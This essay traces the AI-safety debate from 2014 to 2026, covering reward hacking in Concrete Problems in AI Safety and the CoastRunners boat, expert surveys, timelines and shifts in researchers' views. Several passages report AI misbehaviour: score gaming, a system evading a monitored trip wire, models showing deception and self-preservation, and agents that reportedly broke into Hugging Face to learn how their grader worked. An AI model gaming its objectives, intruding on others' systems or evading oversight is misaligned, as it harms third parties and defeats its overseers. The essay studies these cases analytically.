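In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit so that it could take investors' money. That year it also released GPT-2, its last language model for some time with open weights, which anyone could download. It released the next ones on 5 August 2025, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*.

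Heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reported that OpenAI had postponed that release in July over security concerns. OpenAI also deliberately trained the models on dangerous skills, such as planning cyberattacks, to see how much harm a malicious user could do with them. The Decoder described this as a new safety protocol, and it is close to what Alexander's Dr. Good would have done. But keeping its models closed for six years also protected OpenAI's business, and heise online attributed the return to openness partly to Chinese competition, so the record can't show how much of the secrecy was for safety.

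Other evidence about OpenAI's priorities is no easier to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. According to Michigan Public (2026), Musk's lawyers argued in court that OpenAI had abandoned both open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. The jury never ruled on that argument. It found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

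### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Working researchers, speaking outside Reddit, made the defence of alignment research that did most to win over sceptics. In March and April 2015 Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt spoke to the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that Amodei and Steinhardt also advised. Amodei then worked at Baidu, as did Ng, who had just made his remark about Mars. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* lists reducing the risks of AI among the goals that industry might neglect, alongside government operations and technology for developing countries. The three observed that most machine-learning research aimed at accuracy, and that much less examined whether systems were fair or whether a programmer could understand their reasoning. They thought it more important to get the field to consider its social impact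 than to speed it up. AI risk takes up barely a line in the sixteen pages of notes.

A year later the same three were among the six researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which set the subject's agenda. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of AI systems. An accident can happen because the designers chose the wrong objective, because checking the right one often would take too many resources, or because the system does harm while learning or learns too little. From these causes the paper derives five problems, and it illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

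| Problem | What can go wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | The objective covers one task and gives no weight to anything else | It knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
| Avoiding reward hacking | The system finds a way to score highly that defeats the purpose of the score | It disables its own vision, so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check every action, so the system relies on cheaper signals | It must throw out sweet wrappers and keep phones without constantly asking whose they are |
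| Safe exploration | The system does serious damage by trying things out | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | It takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The vase shows how quickly a simple problem becomes a research topic. A designer could subtract points for breaking it, but a room contains countless things that a robot might damage. A more general remedy is to penalise change of any kind. If $s_0$ is the state of the room at the start, $s_i$ its present state and $d$ a measure of the difference between them, the designer subtracts a penalty proportional to

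$$d(s_i, s_0)$$

from the robot's reward. But then the robot has a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room as well. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, which removes other people's changes from the penalty. Doing nothing isn't always harmless, however: a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop. The result also depends on how the designer measures change, since a spinning fan could count as a constant feature of the room or as a room that never stops changing.

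None of this requires a superintelligence, and a graduate student could start on it straight away. Amodei and colleagues suggested a test in which a program must move a block past vases in a simulated room, with a new random layout each time. The test would show whether the program can learn to avoid breaking things without specific instructions. Ng had said he didn't know how to make progress on evil AI, but researchers could study these problems with the field's own methods and test their ideas in experiments that could fail.

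*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was meant to answer the charge of speculation. It states that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could make discussion less precise. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". But the researchers hadn't dropped the long-term concern. In an interview (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei said that Bostrom's scenarios would result if the same problems occurred in a system more powerful than people. He disagreed with the AI safety community about tactics, because he wanted an "empirical feedback loop" in which researchers guess at a fault, test for it and try again.

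Amodei also applied the paper's terms to a harm that had already happened. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, which he attributed partly to distributional shift, because the training data consisted largely of white faces. This made it harder to treat safety research as a distraction from present harms. Critics later found the paper's categories too narrow for such cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real systems and looked for aspects that the original definitions missed.

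Etzioni, who had been so irritated by Musk, approved: "These are the right people asking the right questions." He supported the research because the paper left out Bostrom's conclusion about superintelligence, which he still rejected. A 2018 blog post, *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, quotes him from *The New York Times* as calling worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

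It was still unclear whether remedies tested on weak systems would work on strong ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests guarding against reward hacking with a "trip wire", a deliberate loophole that the designers monitor so they can stop the system if it takes advantage. The paper concedes that a sufficiently capable system might see through the trap and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm. Although the paper was written to avoid extreme scenarios, this possibility is the one Bostrom called the "treacherous turn".

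### The boat that never finished

Six months later, Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and his colleague Jack Clark described a real example of reward hacking in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The post describes training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced.

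The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

This is good evidence for one part of the defenders' case. Competent engineers had chosen a reasonable-looking objective, and the program maximised it in a way they neither intended nor predicted. But it isn't evidence about resistance to shutdown or an intelligence explosion. The engineers could also see the mistake by watching the screen, and a sceptic could fairly call it a bug. Amodei and colleagues had anticipated this reply in the earlier paper, arguing that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that a system can observe only in part, so careful work on each case wouldn't be enough.

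Clark and Amodei proposed remedies including training the program to imitate human players, having people rate its performance, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They warned that a reward inferred by a neural network may be high in "unnatural" regions for no sensible reason, which is the problem with Sutskever's robot. Replacing a crude score with a learned one removes the loophole in the lagoon but may create others that are harder to see, and developers still struggle with these in current models.

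### Russell's case, and Alexander's truce

Russell made his case mainly in essays and talks. On his website, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he summarized it by saying that AI is likely to succeed and that unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits, then asking what people can do now to improve the odds. He expected control to become a central part of AI, as containment is for researchers in nuclear fusion. The comparison is helpful because it makes safety part of the job, but it also shows why that part might go undone. Physicists have to solve containment because a fusion reactor doesn't work without it, whereas a company can sell an AI system long before anyone knows how to control a much stronger one.

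The argument for alignment research does not depend on superintelligence being close. Etzioni had asked AI researchers only when it would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He took this as a sign that few experts saw a threat. In their reply, Russell and Dafoe pointed out that Russell himself had given that answer. They also cited Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents put the chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome from human-level AI at 15% or more.

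Alexander also thought the argument about dates was a distraction. In his May 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, he cites a survey in which researchers on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and notes that Bostrom expected it later. This supports his view that the two camps wanted nearly the same thing. That view fits LeCun reasonably well, but not Ng, who came to call the danger a phantom.

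Even with LeCun, the agreement was partly a matter of wording. An ethics panel like the one he proposed can decide whether anyone should sell Sutskever's robot, but working out how its reward function will make it behave is a technical problem. Alexander's list of concerned researchers has a similar weakness, because it includes people who expected superintelligence whether or not they wanted to control it, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs.

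In May, Alexander treated the possibility of a hard takeoff as a qualification to a general agreement. By December, his whole objection to OpenAI depended on it, because he thought the speed of takeoff determined whether publishing an AI design was generous or reckless.

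## Where the two sides parted and what later evidence shows

### How many researchers dismissed the risk

Etzioni said in a public argument with the writer Sam Harris that philosophers, social scientists and writers sided with Musk in worrying about superintelligence, and that AI researchers did not. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* quotes the argument.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had already surveyed researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong views would have no special reason to accept, and 352 (21%) replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply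 than human workers. On average, respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

Respondents then had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% probability among five possible outcomes. The median probability was 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues also showed some respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument about badly specified objectives. Of those respondents, 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% said the problem was less valuable to work on now than others in the field. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. The typical respondent was therefore closer to LeCun, who took the risk seriously but thought there was plenty of time to address it, than to Ng, who called it a phantom.

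The dates are much less reliable than they look. AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, gives a fuller account in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). It asked some respondents about particular occupations first and then about all of them, and their median chance of full automation within twenty years was 0.01%. Those asked directly about machines that could do every task gave 10% for nearly the same event. A third of respondents also said they had thought little or very little about when it would happen, so many of the probabilities were probably first guesses.

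The survey also asked what people worried about AI misunderstood, and 74 respondents wrote an answer. Thirteen said people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, and ten said they overrated existing systems. Eleven objected to the idea of AI controlling or fighting humanity. Only two said people thought strong AI was further off than it was. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, took most of the complaints about how far away AGI was to express a single view, that AI could do only a few well-specified things and that even a machine able to live successfully as a rat was a wildly ambitious goal. She accepted this as a reason to expect AGI later than she had. But she suspected that researchers had misread their opponents. Researchers who assumed that nobody worries about things decades ahead would conclude that anyone worried about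 AI expected it soon. They would be wrong about Bostrom, who expected human-level AI later than the average researcher did.

Interviews picked up some attitudes that questionnaires missed. In July 2017 the blogger Jeff Kaufman interviewed researchers to find out why they disagreed so much. According to Kaufman (2017), in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, many didn't know that anyone was trying to reduce the risk. Others associated the effort with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the latter's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of safe AI. One pointed to a 2003 recruitment page on which Yudkowsky said he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project*, found opinions of MIRI's work and Musk's comments so low that he feared a lasting split between the two communities. Some of the scorn was for the people making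 the argument, and a researcher who felt it could still have put the chance of extinction at a few per cent in a confidential survey.

The newest survey in the same series, from October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues again found a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, while the median for an extremely good one had halved to 10%. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority had risen from 49% to 70%, but 55% still attributed other people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings.

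*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked a different question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and its results seem at first to contradict this. It analysed replies from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, and 5.1% named hype. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and for offering extinction as a ready-made topic. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part in the 2023 survey for much the same reason, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

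That criticism is fair, but asking for a single worry biases the answers in the other direction. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may reasonably name misinformation instead, because it is already happening. The two results are compatible, and together they show that Etzioni was partly right. Few researchers have ever named superintelligence as their top worry, but most did not think the problem was imaginary. A survey that asked the same people both questions, with the open one first, would show how much of the 5% comes from the prompting.

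A forum can easily give a different impression, because a survey weights every respondent equally while a thread contains only what people cared enough to post. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and decades away has little reason to post about it. Forum users also include students and hobbyists, whom these surveys did not cover. Researchers also misjudge one another's opinions. In 2016, more than half said they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, although the answers varied enormously. AI Impacts remarked that it is hard to tell from public statements whether a view belongs to a loud minority or is the tip of an "opinion iceberg".

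### How far off it was

LeCun gave no date for "very, very far," so no event can quite refute it. Musk gave a limit of ten years, which passed in November 2024 without anything on the scale of the existential threat he had described in October 2014. Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years" are far from over, but the argument he drew from translation systems now looks weak, because language models have become very capable even though they still need far more text than any person reads.

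The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the best performance in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, in about 34 years, and to routinely produce publishable theorems in about 43 years, around 2059. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats AI's upheaval of mathematics as having already happened. The researchers were too optimistic about housework, expecting a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within six years. In November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil still expected robots to do laundry at roughly human speed only in the following year.

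AI researchers' forecast for their own jobs may be the most important one. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could fully replace AI researchers, the median answer was 0% within ten years and 1% within twenty. Patel now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects this to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it would take at least most of a decade. He changed his mind after watching AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and he argues that AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies.

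This is Bostrom's fourth step with a date added. In terms of the formula $dI/dt = O/R$, Patel's evidence is mostly about $O$, the effort going into improvement, which rises as AI takes over the research, and less about $R$, the difficulty of the next improvement. Patel doesn't claim that AI can already do office work in general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it naive to ask why a system like GPT-6 hasn't automated all white-collar jobs, because the models still lack basic learning abilities.

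Others who follow the field closely disagree about how fast AI will advance. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The median expert in a larger panel was far more cautious, giving AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expecting it in 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed April and May 2026).

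| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" | Within five years, ten at most |
| Ng, 2015 | Evil AI | Perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Even chance by 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | The same | Even chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
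| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. The panel also answered before the three months in which Patel changed his mind, and its forecasts were already lagging behind progress in May. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

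Waiting until 2029 will provide useful but limited evidence. An explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo's estimate over Erdil's by a factor of at least 2.5, and its absence would favour Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6. For safety, the pace of progress may matter more than the date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. LeCun's reassurance in 2014 depended on having that time.

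### Whether early work could help

Kaufman first assumed that researchers who thought safety work premature believed AGI was further away, but reports in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) that this was wrong. According to *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), a better predictor of their view was whether they expected AGI to resemble current systems. Practising on current systems would prepare engineers for AGI only if the two were similar.

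Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the sceptical case in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). He had found deep learning more brittle than he expected, with results that often depended on getting many settings just right, and he thought AGI needed several conceptual breakthroughs. He also worried that people concerned about AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with one another but that nobody had tested in the world. He said that this probably wasn't progress, since there was no way to tell whether it was. He liked the research programme of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and did similar work himself, but he treated it as ordinary machine learning with present uses. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei likewise said that the most valuable safety research also helped with current problems, and that researchers could pursue it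 like any other work in the field.

Later work has partly tested one of these judgements. According to *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017), Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, thought a new paper on training a system from people's preferences between pairs of its actions was good work. But he thought it very unlikely to make AGI safer, because systems that reached AGI would look very different. Developers later used the method to turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it did transfer to much stronger systems. Littman and Wiedenbeck doubted that such systems would lead to AGI, and that question remains open. MIRI's theoretical programme, Littman's example of untested work, has had no comparable success.

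Littman's demand for tests in the world is easier to meet now that AI systems act in it. Krakovna's October 2026 post *Was the HuggingFace hacking incident scheming?* describes how OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to learn how their evaluation grader worked. About a thousand agents coordinated the attack on an improvised message board. Like the CoastRunners boat, they pursued the score and not what it stood for. Unlike the boat, which stayed inside its game, they broke into another company's computers as a step towards a better grade, which is the sort of intermediate goal that Bostrom predicts in his third step.

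In 2015 this break-in would have sounded like one of Bostrom's stories, and it fits badly with Etzioni's comparison of software to a calculator. But it falls far short of an existential risk, which requires a system strong enough to defeat everyone trying to stop it. The agents were trying to find out how a grader worked, and a break-in at one company is little evidence that any system could overpower its makers. A single incident also can't show how common such behaviour is, or whether it increases as models become more capable.

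A better test would be to correct the behaviour in one generation of models and see whether it stays corrected in stronger ones, including when they have no sign that they are being watched. Repeated success would support the sceptics. If each generation needed a new fix and hid the behaviour better, the case for worry would be much stronger, though nobody can safely test the last step of Bostrom's argument.

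### Whether distant dangers crowd out present harms

Etzioni and Ng said that talk of superintelligence distracted people from jobs and privacy, but neither measured whether it did. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate social harm or as a benefit, then asked how worried they were about various risks. If talk of catastrophe were a distraction, people who had read about it should have cared less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

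The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. Hoes's sympathy for the doomsayers is unlikely to explain the result, because she called their worry "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, in a message that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes. O'Donovan and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern among researchers. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to mention existential risk or alignment, and also more likely to mention privacy (5% versus 2%).

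But Etzioni complained that the actual issues were losing the public's attention, and Ng that leaders were misallocating resources. This kind of experiment measures what people say shortly after reading a few headlines, not what happens after years of them. It also can't show how ministers divide their time or foundations divide their grants. People can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a foundation that spends more of its budget on one has less for the other. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Testing the stronger claim would require tracking funding and legislation to see whether work on bias or privacy shrank where work on existential risk grew.

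### Who changed their minds

Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Bengio and Hinton now publicly warn about existential risk from AI.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. He was struck by the pace of progress and by an advantage digital systems have over brains. Thousands of copies of a network can learn different things and share them almost at once, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly through language. He has since put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%.

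Bengio, who once blamed science fiction for the worry, was also surprised by how capable ChatGPT was. When he launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, he also cited as a concern that leading models had shown signs of deception and self-preservation in experiments. As a remedy, he proposes an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. This relies on the distinction Etzioni drew in 2014 between intelligence and autonomy. Etzioni found the distinction reassuring, but Bengio thinks companies are erasing it by building agents.

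LeCun hasn't changed his mind. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S.", and at the end of 2025 he left Meta (formerly Facebook) to start a company around a different approach. He argues that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world, remember properly or plan. Robots still struggle to fold laundry, which supports at least his point about the physical world. He wants to give later systems objectives and guardrails that they can't override, and he regards this as an engineering problem, much like making a jet engine safe. But somebody would have to specify what the machine must never do, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a cleaning robot knocking over a vase to show how hard it is to anticipate everything that should be forbidden.
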